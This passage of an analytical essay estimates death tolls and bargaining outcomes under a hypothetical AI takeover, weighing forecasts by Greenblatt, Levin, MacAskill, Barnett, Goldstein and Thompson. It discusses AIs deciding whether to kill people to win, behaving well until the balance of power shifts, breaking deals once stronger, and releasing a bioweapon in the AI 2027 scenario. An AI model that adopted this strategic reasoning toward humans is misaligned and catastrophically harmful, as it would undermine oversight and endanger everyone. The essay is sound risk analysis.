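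Greenblatt puts the chance that such wishes cause many deaths at 8 per cent, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

### Survival under bad conditions

An AI that wants people to survive may keep them alive in whatever way uses the fewest resources and still satisfies it. On Greenblatt's figures, an AI willing to devote a hundred-billionth of its resources to this could upload everyone but might not be willing to save Earth. It could also boil the oceans and keep people in shelters.

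Greenblatt counts uploading as survival only if the person agrees to it or would agree after thinking it over. In the discussion of his notes, he accepted that a person whose scan is stored but never run has also died, though he expects that an AI with any reason to run the scans would do so, because it would take almost no resources. One reader described a harder case, in which the AI lets people choose between a bare life in a shelter and a far richer one as software. Most people might choose the software, but it is doubtful that they would be consenting freely.

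Giving survivors decent conditions would not take many more of the AI's resources than giving them bad ones. Greenblatt estimates that a patient AI would lose a negligible amount by giving humanity a whole star after a few decades, compared with what it would lose from the initial delay. So the survivors' lives would depend mainly on what the AI wanted for them, and much less on how many resources it was willing to give up.

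A stronger motive could even make things worse. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay warns that an AI could care a great deal about a distorted version of people and lock them in a palace of artificial pleasure. Another commenter criticises writers who say that AIs will keep people alive without mentioning fates worse than death. That criticism is fair for fatality estimates in general. Greenblatt acknowledges in a footnote that survivors could face such fates, but gives no probability for them.

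MacAskill expects a much milder outcome, and thinks that in most cases of human disempowerment people would generally feel fine about it. Even then, they would have virtually no say over the future.

### Greenblatt's arithmetic

None of the inputs below comes from a measurement. Everything in the table assumes a takeover.

| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI has at least a small motive to spare people | 85% | Guess |
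| A small motive is not enough | 20%, later cut to 15% | Guess |
| The AI has a large motive to spare people | 30% | Guess |
| Expansion kills a high fraction of people | 25% | Calculation, adjusted by judgement |
| Expansion causes extinction | 15% | Guess |
| An active wish to harm causes extinction | 4% | Guess |
| The takeover itself causes extinction, if expansion does not | 5% | Guess |
| Average share of people who die if there is no extinction | 35% | Combined from other guesses |
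| Extinction by any route | About 25% | Sum, rounded |
| Expected share of people who die | About 50% | Calculation, rounded |

The calculation for expansion starts with the chance that a small motive exists and is enough, which is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Some AIs would have a large motive, which would usually overcome the obstacles, so Greenblatt lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent, giving 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises the chance that most people survive this route to about 75 per cent. In the other 25 per cent, a high fraction of people die, and he guesses that extinction accounts for 15 of those 25 points.

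Adding the extinction risks gives 15 + 4 + 5 = 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. This slightly overstates the total, because the 5 per cent applies only if expansion has not already killed everyone. If the three risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22 per cent, but the difference doesn't matter with inputs this rough.

Expected deaths are then

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

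Greenblatt doesn't show how he gets the 35 per cent, but his other guesses give nearly the same figure. He guesses that, among people who escape extinction, expansion would kill about 16 per cent, a drive for power would kill about 21 per cent, and an active wish to harm would kill perhaps 4 per cent. If these risks are independent, the share who die is 1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.96, or about 36 per cent.

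The 85 per cent chance that a motive exists matters far more than any other input. One reader who liked the argument's structure put the chance of even a little caring at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the chance that a motive exists and is enough falls to 0.15 × 0.85, or about 13 per cent, and expansion would kill most people in the large majority of takeovers. Doubling the extinction risk from an active wish to harm would add only about four percentage points to the total. The best place to start disputing Greenblatt's result is therefore whether AIs would care about people at all, or whether anybody would pay them to act as if they did.

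### Levin's two-peaked forecast

John Clark Levin, who thinks highly of Greenblatt's work in general, published a very different forecast in 2026. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to kill either very few people or nearly everyone:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1 and 99 per cent of people die | 8% |
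| Fewer than 1 per cent of people die | 63% |

Levin's three probabilities cover every outcome of superintelligence, including those without a takeover, so the 29 per cent here can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25 per cent. Levin's only figure that assumes a takeover is his estimate that it would kill about 89 per cent of people in expectation.

Levin doesn't give his probability of takeover, but it can be estimated. If half of all people die on average in the middle group, the expected share of people who die across all outcomes is 0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.33, ignoring the few deaths in the last group. Dividing this by the 89 per cent expected to die given takeover puts the probability of takeover at about 0.33 / 0.89 = 0.37, which is the sum of the first two rows.

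So almost none of Levin's 63 per cent can be takeovers. If there is a takeover, his implied chance of extinction or a tiny remnant is about 0.29 / 0.37, or 78 per cent. His forecast has two peaks across all futures, but the hopeful one is mostly made up of worlds where people keep control, so only one peak remains after a takeover.

Levin expects extreme outcomes mainly because people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately, and either they would stop the AI in time or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care about people enough not to exterminate them, but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. Levin thinks few AIs would care about people to that degree.

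This is a good argument about a struggle that people still have some chance of winning. It's weaker once the AI holds effectively all power, which is the case Greenblatt discusses. Resistance might then be only a nuisance, and an AI with enough robots could disarm or imprison people without killing them.

Levin also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Unlike humanity, though, an airliner's passengers are all in one place. Scientific American describes the opposite hypothesis, that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe them out. Dispersal does protect people against bombs, but not against an AI that makes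 the whole planet uninhabitable.

Past conquests have often killed a large share of a population without wiping it out. The Moriori survived but lost most of their population, and the German invasion killed more than a tenth of the Soviet population. But those conquerors needed a habitable planet, so Levin could reasonably say that such outcomes are less likely with AI.

Levin's last argument is a challenge to the whole method of comparing costs. When present-day AIs defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a confused or openly malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even at great cost to itself. Greenblatt does allow for irrational AIs, but only as one of several reasons why a small motive might not be enough, all of which share his 20 per cent. If Levin is right about how misaligned AIs tend to behave, that is probably too low. (An AI that confused might also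 find it harder to take over.)

Part of the disagreement about middle outcomes comes from reading an average as a prediction. Greenblatt's death rate of around 35 per cent is an average over many possible takeovers. It would be about the same if nearly everyone died in a third of them and almost nobody in the rest. That is compatible with the view of Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, who finds a rate of around 35 per cent implausible and expects either under 5 per cent or over 95 per cent. The real difference between Greenblatt and Levin is the chance they give to the worst outcome after a takeover. Greenblatt puts it at about 25 per cent and Levin at nearly 80 per cent, even if Levin's figure includes some worlds with a few survivors.

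### Estimates that answer a different question

Some other estimates measure something different from these, though they look comparable. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, whereas Greenblatt's 50 per cent is the expected share of people who die.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) starts from sets of events that might be representative of extinction or takeover by a superhuman AI. It estimates that AI's expected share of control over the world is much larger than the chance of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic. The result supports forecasting control and extinction separately, but the paper doesn't estimate how many people would die in a takeover.

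In May 2026 MacAskill estimated that if AI disempowered humanity, the chance of the human species continuing past 2100 would be more than 50 per cent, and maybe 80 per cent or more. At 80 per cent, the chance of extinction by then would be 20 per cent, close to Greenblatt's figure. But the two estimates cover different things. Disempowerment could also happen gradually, without a takeover, which would probably kill fewer people. Greenblatt counts deaths for 300 years after a takeover, while MacAskill's estimate is about the survival of the species, which could continue even after billions of people had died.

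MacAskill reasons that only a tiny fraction of AIs would need to care a tiny amount about keeping some humans around. The possible motives he lists include nostalgia, promises the AIs made to win people over, and a wish to run scientific experiments on humans.

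## How cost and harm move as AI grows more capable

A takeover will usually become cheaper for an AI as it grows more capable. The change in harm to humans is harder to predict. A stronger AI has less need to kill people to win, but it also has less reason to spare them, because it has less to fear from them and less use for their work.

The table follows one AI through three levels of capability. The figures are illustrative, and I chose them to keep the arithmetic easy. "The prize" is everything the AI and humanity would be fighting over.

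| | Near parity | Clear superiority | Overwhelming superiority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's chance of winning without mass killing | 50% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| AI's chance of winning with mass killing | 70% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| Conflict cost, as a share of the prize | 20% | 2% | Almost 0 |
| What the AI gives up by not killing to win | 20% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| What mainly decides the harm to people | How much killing helps the AI to win | Whether the AI minds killing even slightly | The cost of sparing and the motive to spare |

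When AI and humans are almost equally powerful, each side can do the other great damage. Mass killing may then be the AI's surest way to win, because it would remove the soldiers, engineers and officials who could stop the AI. The AI in the table would hold back only if it were willing to give up more than a fifth of the prize to avoid the killing.

States at war sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities or civilians, which would make it hard for humans and AIs to settle on limits even if both wanted to avoid total war. People could offer to leave the AI's data centres alone, but those are the targets people would most need to destroy.

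Once the AI is clearly more powerful than humans, killing adds very little to its chances of taking over, so even a modest dislike of killing can save many lives. But the same dislike may no longer prevent the takeover. Suppose the AI expects 40 per cent of the prize if it stays peaceful, and minds mass killing as much as losing 15 per cent of the prize.

- **Near parity:** war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 per cent to it without mass killing and 70 − 20 − 15 = 35 per cent with it. Both are below 40, so it keeps the peace.
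- **Clear superiority:** war is worth 95 − 2 = 93 per cent without mass killing and 96 − 2 − 15 = 79 per cent with it. It takes over and doesn't massacre anyone.

This AI has become more dangerous to people's freedom without becoming a mass killer. An AI that didn't mind killing at all would attack at both capability levels and choose mass killing each time.

Milder takeovers could still kill more people overall if they became more common. If one AI in ten would attempt a takeover when near parity with humans, and each attempt killed half of humanity, expected deaths would be 5 per cent of the population. If six in ten would attempt one when clearly superior to humans, and each attempt killed a tenth of humanity, expected deaths would be 6 per cent.

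If an AI is overwhelmingly superior, people can't do anything that would noticeably hurt it. Their survival then depends on whether its motive to spare them outweighs what it would lose by doing so. A patient AI with no rivals would probably lose very little.

### Ants, and why weak AIs might kill more

Goldstein studies only AIs with roughly human-level power, because conflict costs shrink as the gap in power grows. He says that strategic models of conflict "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills".

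The remark explains why he leaves much stronger AIs out of his paper, but it should not reassure anyone. A builder who clears a plot of land can destroy an ants' nest and lose almost nothing himself. Ants as a whole do well mainly because people leave most of the ground alone, and an AI's industrial expansion might leave no ground untouched.

Christiano, however, argued in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that weak AIs have more reason to kill than strong ones. A weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat. It might also have no reliable way to make people harmless other than killing them. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to make humans very unlikely to cause serious trouble.

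Goldstein and Christiano can both be right, because Goldstein describes what the stronger side loses in a fight and Christiano describes one reason to kill. People destroy ant-hills because they want the land or weren't looking, not because they fear the ants will win. Growing stronger doesn't stop people from wanting land or failing to look.

Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks that even a very strong AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building a rival. If Christiano's figure is right, killing them would save so little that the difference would matter only to an AI with almost no concern for people.

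### The danger of a changing balance

An AI's shift from near parity with humans to superiority can itself cause a war. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem. A deal that suits both sides today may not suit the AI once it is stronger, and people know this in advance.

The table's figures show how large the problem could be. Suppose people would also lose 20 per cent of the prize by fighting a war near parity. If we ignore mass killing, fighting now is worth 50 − 20 = 30 per cent to them. If they wait until the AI is clearly superior, the bargaining formula gives 100 − 95 + 2 = 7 per cent as the most it will concede. The AI could promise them 40 per cent forever, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

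People who foresaw this might attack the AI early, when it had the most to gain from killing them. The AI would instead have an incentive to behave well until the balance had shifted.

Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, which would remove some of the pressure to fight before it is too late. If the cap were near parity, the AI would also still lose a lot in a takeover, but a war that broke out anyway could be extremely deadly.

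### Rivalry among AIs

An AI can be overwhelmingly stronger than people but only about as strong as a rival AI. Defeating people would then take almost no effort, but sparing them could make it lose the race against its rival. Christiano compares this to a weak AI fighting humans, because in both cases the AI faces an opponent about as strong as itself.

Competition could also favour the AIs that care least about people. If one AI stops to build shelters while its rival goes on building factories, the rival is more likely to win. People's survival would then depend on the AI that didn't build shelters.

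The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together. If both waited ten days, neither would fall behind, and each would lose only the tiny amount that an AI without rivals would lose. Each would need a way to check that the other had paused, and at least one would need a motive to propose the pause.

Soares doubts that AIs would have long fights over resources, because he expects one of them to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the cost of sparing would soon drop back to what it is for an AI without rivals. People would still have to survive until then, and a short race could make each day of it more valuable. (Soares is pessimistic about what comes afterwards too, because he doubts that the winner would care about people in a way that kept them alive as themselves.)

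### When AIs no longer need workers

Powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones instead of destroying them. The economist Garett Jones took this as evidence that superintelligence won't lead to doom. *AGI & War*, a short reply, argues that this restraint depends on where wealth comes from. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, but most of what Mexico produces comes from the work of its people, so killing or occupying them would destroy much of the country's value.

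Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, 60 from people's work and 40 from land and machines. An invader who drives the workers away can get at most 40, and probably less, since somebody has to run the machines. If AIs later do nearly all the work and people contribute only 1 of the 100 units, the same invader can get 99.

The essay leaves out other reasons for peace, such as alliances and the risk of retaliation, which could still protect a country whose workers no longer had much economic value. But retaliation could do little harm to an AI with overwhelming superiority, so most of the protection would have to come from other sources.

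Even if comparative advantage left people some useful work, it might not pay enough to live on. If an AI can do somebody's job for a dollar a day, no employer has a commercial reason to pay a person more. Soares makes a similar point about horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

Unlike most factors, labour affects both the cost of a takeover to the AI and the harm to humans. While an AI needs human workers, a takeover that killed them would have a high cost for the AI, and it would also have a reason to keep them alive after winning. Once robots can do the work, a takeover costs the AI less and people are less safe.

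An AI might become militarily strong before it can do without human workers. For example, it might be able to seize every weapon years before it had enough robots to keep the power stations running. During those years it could take over at little loss to itself, but killing everyone would be ruinous because it would still need people to run the power stations. So people could live through the takeover and die later, when the robots were ready.

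The race ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows roughly this order. People hand more and more authority to AIs they have come to trust, and the AIs build a robot economy. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other, so people don't die because of rivalry between them. Once the AIs can manage without humans, they release a biological weapon that kills nearly everyone.

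The scenario shows why someone who checked on people's welfare soon after the AIs gained control could be much too optimistic, though it can't show how likely any of this is.

### Losing control without a fight

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit, perhaps without a fight, as AIs become better than human experts at one task after another. Businesses would replace workers with AIs, and then the managers who make the decisions. AI-generated material would shape culture. Governments would run more efficiently, with less and less need for citizens to take part.

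Part of the argument is that governments respond to people because they need them. A state funded by AI companies instead of workers' taxes has less reason to look after the workers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares the likely result to countries that live mainly off oil.

The paper's claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens. Both are monarchies in which citizens have little say over who rules, so they are better examples of how people can be fairly well off without much power.

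The conflict cost of this process is zero because it involves no conflict, but that figure doesn't measure how people will fare. They might be comfortable, or they might own nothing, have no work to sell and depend on institutions that no longer need them. In the worst case, they could lose their lives as well as their influence, even if no AI ever attacked them.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. A city that lets software run its traffic lights gives up little control if the council can switch the software off next week. It gives up much more if switching it off would stop the buses, ambulances and food deliveries, and nobody remembers how to run them by hand.

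#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues portray people as far too passive. Their account includes many ways in which each loss of influence speeds up the next, but hardly any in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows the process. They consider a revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

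Jedlička expects much more resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. That would make a worldwide and permanent loss of influence less likely.

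Fear of AI could change how AI develops before the most powerful systems exist. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations about AI. If enough people believed that AI was about to take over, they might force governments to stop anyone from building it.

These are good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but weaker evidence about how it would end. The machine-breakers didn't keep the machines out, and Jedlička accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI that could do their work would end that need. Screenwriters can win concessions from a studio that can't make films without them, but they would find it harder if the studio could.

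So the timing of resistance matters a great deal. People can halt the economy while it still runs on their work, but they may have nothing left to withhold once AIs run the factories and the police. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently fix a society's path.

Resistance could also turn a bloodless process into a violent one. If it succeeded, people might keep control of their future but lose many lives. If it failed, they could lose both control and lives. Jedlička gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and the historical examples are too different from AI to be a basis for estimating them.

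### Where things stand

Today's AI seems to be well short of near parity. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave their own assessment. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

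They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

Limited capability is a good reason to expect no takeover now, but that reason will disappear if models become capable enough. It is also not evidence about whether a future AI would have a motive to spare people. Anthropic's rating for this risk had already risen from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger.

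How long the limits last depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined that question with much more access to internal data. It found that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

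## How to check arguments that people would fare well

Some writers expect people to do well because the AI would lose too much in a war. Others think the AI could win so easily that it would have no reason to be brutal, or that killing everyone would be too difficult. If we write out each argument step by step, we find a gap where it moves from a claim about how much the AI would lose or how hard its task would be to a claim about something else.

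### "War is wasteful, so AIs will trade with us"

Matthew Barnett, now at the AI start-up Mechanize, made this case in April 2024 in a comment on Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Leong's forum post shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because power is useful for so many different goals. Barnett's argument against this, with the optimistic conclusion that readers may draw from it, runs roughly as follows:

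1. War destroys resources and is risky, so both sides would do better to agree on a division without fighting.
2. This is true whatever the two sides value and however unequal their power.
3. Rational, well-informed sides that can negotiate will therefore usually reach a deal.
4. So AIs will usually compromise with people.
5. So people will fare well.

Steps 1 to 4 are about the losses from war, so step 5, which is about people's lives, follows from them only if the deal leaves people enough to live on and the AIs keep to it.

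Barnett bases step 2 on ordinary economics. A standard simple model assumes that people care nothing for strangers, and economists who extend it to firms and countries rarely find that war is the normal result. He also asks people what they would expect from genetically engineered humans who became much cleverer than everyone else, and most predict trade. People who argue that AI is risky tend to explain this by saying that the engineered humans would share our values, but Barnett thinks the losses from war are enough to explain it.

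Dung replied with a different thought experiment, about a single, unified human agent who is powerful enough to take control of humanity and cares nothing for anyone else's freedom or welfare. He finds it plausible that this agent would try to take control, often with terrible results. He thinks the outcome would be hard to predict if the agent were less unified or cared a little about others.

Barnett answered that the economic models still apply when the two sides differ greatly in power. A deal does still exist in that case, but its terms depend on the difference in power. As an AI's chance of winning a war approaches certainty and its losses approach zero, the most it will concede also approaches zero. People could then avoid a war by handing over everything, so Barnett could be right that there would be peace even if Dung is right about what it would be like.

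The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that economists still don't agree on why human wars happen, so there is no strong case for deferring to their models. He also doubted that people could trust a deal, because they would consume a lot and produce little, and societies have often killed or dispossessed such groups, such as landlords after communist takeovers.

#### Getting rich lawfully

Barnett has also argued that once AIs had grown rich by lawfully selling their work, they would have little to gain by stealing from people, who would own very little by comparison. He compares them to Jeff Bezos, who has no need to steal from a minimum-wage worker.

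But Barnett also expects people to live comfortably on the capital they own when AI arrives. That weakens the first argument, which relies on people having too little to be worth robbing. At the start, they would own practically all the land, power stations and computers.

To close this gap, Barnett appeals to the rule of law. He argues that AIs would want secure property because other AIs could rob them too, and because newer models would eventually make them obsolete. Similarly, he says, well-run societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, since younger people would worry that they might be next. This is a sensible reason for AIs to protect old AIs, but it protects people only if the AIs can't, or don't want to, write a rule that leaves humans out. Another researcher made a similar objection to Barnett, that AIs able to take over together could simply share everything among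 themselves.

Even if the law holds, it may not help most people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which people no longer earn wages but a small fraction still draw a large income from capital. Everyone else would depend on that group, the state or the AIs for support.

In January 2025, commenting on a post by Kulveit, Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good. He pointed to the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution. The comparison is useful but supports neither side, because many British dukes kept their estates for generations afterwards, while Russian nobles lost theirs within a few years of 1917.

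### How much would people get?

Anyone who says people would receive a certain percentage has to say what it is a percentage of. In the earlier bargaining example, the much stronger AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and would concede at most 1.1 per cent of the prize. If the prize is Earth's land, that share is an area about the size of Iran.

One of Barnett's critics estimates that people would need more than 5 per cent of the world's land even if everyone lived as densely as in Bangladesh, at 1,300 people per square kilometre. For eight billion people the figure is between 4 and 5 per cent, depending on whether we count Antarctica, but that is still about four times the share the AI would concede. Farming alone now takes up about a third of all land.

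The same percentages look very different when the prize is larger:

| What the two sides divide | 1.1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | A billionth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth's land | An area the size of Iran | Slightly more than Northern Ireland | 15 hectares |
| The Sun's output | 24 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth | 220,000 times | About twice |
| The reachable universe | About 11 million galaxies | About 100,000 galaxies | About one galaxy |

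(The last row assumes that a billionth of the reachable universe is one galaxy.)

Barnett once described a future in which AIs own 99.99 per cent of the universe and every human is still many orders of magnitude richer than today. The arithmetic works, but people would benefit only if they survived until they received their share. That could take a few million years if the share is a distant galaxy, and they could lose their farmland much sooner. The critic points out that an AI would want Earth's resources most at the very beginning, when it had little else to build with. So a good deal has to include food and somewhere to live in the meantime.

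The AI's loss from a conflict is also measured as a share of the prize, so it shrinks as the prize grows. If the prize is the reachable universe, a patient AI would lose mostly time in a war.

If the AI is certain to win a war, it will concede at most what it would lose by fighting. Greenblatt thinks sparing Earth would probably delay the AI by less than a year. If a war would delay it by ten years, it would lose less by sparing Earth, so people could bargain for Earth. If it could win in a week with almost no damage, it would rather fight than wait several months. Bargaining alone would then not save Earth, and the AI would need some other motive to spare people.

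Barnett thinks that by default people will receive less than 1 per cent of world income but live well. Whether they would depends partly on how large the world economy becomes. At exactly 1 per cent, their total income would match today's only once the economy was 100 times larger, which would take about 18 years at 30 per cent growth a year and about 156 years at 3 per cent. Until then, people would need a larger share to avoid getting poorer. Even afterwards, they would be competing with AIs for a fixed amount of land.

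### Why a deal could fail

Barnett accepts that rational sides sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's strength, can't commit to a deal or can't divide what they both want. He sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and AIs. Goldstein thinks the first two problems are especially likely in this case, and that the two sides may also have no shared way to limit a war.

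#### Poor information

Wei Dai gave Barnett an example in which the AIs think they have a 99 per cent chance of winning and people think they themselves have a 50 per cent chance. If each side would lose a tenth of the prize by fighting, the AIs will demand at least 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 of it, and people will let them have at most 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. A deal is possible only if the two sides together would lose at least 0.49 of the prize by fighting.

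Barnett agreed that a war could start like this and was willing to call it plausible, meaning a chance of perhaps more than 10 per cent. But he didn't think it was the default. He said that people already misjudge each other, yet at any given time most of them are not living in a war zone.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect worse misjudgements with AI. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people may assume that machines will always obey, and so put the human chance of victory at 100 per cent. Both sides would also have reason to bluff.

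An AI could correct people's mistake by showing them what it can do, but a convincing demonstration might kill people or reveal an advantage that the AI would rather keep secret.

If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, only people's fear of war can make up for a disagreement about who would win. With the same estimates of 99 and 50 per cent, people would accept the AI's terms only if they expected the war to do them harm worth at least 0.49 of the prize. The resulting peace would leave them with at most a hundredth of the prize.

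#### Shifting power

People have less reason to trust an AI's promise if the AI will soon be strong enough to break it. Goldstein adds that some deals would themselves change the balance of power. Suppose people want a switch that turns the AI off, and the AI wants the right to improve itself. The deal they reached would affect each side's strength in later bargaining, as when neighbouring countries argue over high ground. A compromise that let the AI improve a little would also make it a little stronger the next time they disagreed.

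The speed of the change matters too. If power shifts gradually, people and the AI may be able to keep adjusting the deal. A sudden jump in the AI's abilities leaves no time for that, and people who expect one have a reason to attack first. Goldstein compares such an attack to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

People might be able to hold the AI to its promise with a device that destroys valuable resources if the AI cheats. The device would work by increasing what the AI would lose in a conflict, and it would have to stay beyond the AI's reach as the AI grew stronger. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, says that the infrastructure for such deals does not yet exist.

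#### No shared limits on war

Even enemies often agree to hold back, for example by not using poison gas. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side can expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too.

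Countries usually settle on limits obvious to both sides, such as a coastline or a ban on a whole class of weapons. Many of these limits would mean little to an AI that has no territory and can't catch a disease. Its data centres might also be inside human cities, so people could not attack them without endangering their own civilians.

Goldstein discusses one remedy, a published list of penalties, which might match each human city with a cluster of computers that the AI would lose for attacking that city. This gives the AI a reason to spare the city only if losing the computers would hurt it, and it might not if the AI had copied itself elsewhere. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could have borders.

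Missing limits affect how much harm a war does more directly than how likely it is to start. A conflict could begin over a simple misjudgement and then kill billions because neither side knew where the other would stop.

### "An AI that could win easily would have no need to hurt us"

This argument is much shorter:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI could take over at almost no cost to itself.
2. It would not need to kill people in order to win or to stay in power.
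3. So it would not kill them.

Step 2 removes one reason for killing people, but step 3 assumes that there are no others, such as industrial expansion. The missing premise is that the AI has a strong enough motive to spare people.

Barnett has used this argument too, saying that people's weakness makes them easy to kill but makes killing them almost pointless, since they are no threat. That is hard to reconcile with his argument that war is wasteful, which depends on the AI losing a lot by fighting.

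Suppose people own a hundredth of everything. If the AI would lose two hundredths by taking it by force, it will leave them alone. If people become so weak that the AI would lose only a ten-thousandth, it gains by taking their property. It may not need to kill anyone to do so, but people now depend on its goodwill, because the AI would no longer lose more from a war than it gained.

The two arguments never apply in the same situation, so a forecast that treats them as separate safeguards will be too optimistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI would lose a lot or only a little in a conflict. If the first argument holds 80 per cent of the time when the AI would lose a lot, and the second holds 80 per cent of the time when it would lose a little, people fare well 80 per cent of the time. Someone who assumed that both arguments applied everywhere and failed independently would calculate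 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 per cent.

A writer can argue both that war would damage the AI too much to be worthwhile and that the AI would be too strong to need violence, but this takes an extra premise. One such premise is that war stays too damaging until the AI is so strong that it doesn't need violence. But there could be a dangerous period in between, when war would do the AI little enough damage to be worthwhile and killing people would still make victory a little more likely. Another premise is that other AIs would punish an attack on humans. Conflict could then badly damage the attacker however weak people were, but the writer would have to explain why the other AIs would punish the attack.

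### "Even an all-powerful AI would need our work"

The zinc model by Thompson, an economist, offers a reason for a powerful AI to keep people alive that requires neither kindness nor fear. Thompson weakens people's position step by step and asks what the AI would do:

- **People can punish theft.** The AI buys zinc if the punishment is harsh enough and people would really carry it out.
- **People can't punish theft but can leave.** Several equally strong AIs rule different areas. Each takes only part of the zinc, because people would otherwise move to a rival that takes less.
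- **People can't leave either.** A patient AI taxes them and leaves enough for them to keep producing.
- **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** People produce just enough for themselves until the AI pays in advance for more.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. He thinks an AI would probably be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

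All of this depends on people's output remaining valuable to the AI. In the earlier example, a patient AI took 40 tonnes a year from people instead of robbing them of everything at once. If robots could produce 45 tonnes a year on the same land, the AI would do better without the people.

Patience could even become dangerous. Suppose the AI would get nothing for five years while it replaced people with robots, then 45 tonnes a year forever. With a yearly discount factor of δ, replacing them is better than taxing them if

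45 × δ⁵ > 40,

which is true when δ is above about 0.977. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep the people and one with 0.99 would replace them. In Thompson's model patience is what protects people from being robbed, but here the more patient AI is the one that gets rid of them.

Thompson relies on comparative advantage to argue that human work would stay valuable. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people produce more than the AI could get from the land, water and energy they use. If people's work is worth 1 to the AI and their farmland is worth 2, the AI gains by taking the farmland, even if it loses the work.

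Payment in advance has the same weakness. Suppose trading with people is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 40, because it can get some zinc elsewhere. In Thompson's model, the AI pays them if it values a reward one period later at 80 per cent or more of the same reward now. If it finds better mines and ignoring people becomes worth 49, the threshold rises to 98 per cent. If ignoring them is worth more than 50, the AI won't pay, however patient it is. Thompson treats being ignored as fairly harmless because people still have their subsistence, but they would have much less if the AI built over their fields.

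He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that they would be willing to offer more the worse the harm was. But however willing they were, it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

Even if the model works as intended, people may not fare well. Thompson acknowledges that the AI might enslave them, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these increased output. Such an owner would have no reason to feed somebody who will never work again. So the model supports the claim that some people would survive, and perhaps that the AI would avoid pointless cruelty to useful workers, but not that humanity would be free or that everybody would live.

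### "Killing everyone is hard, so a takeover is unlikely"

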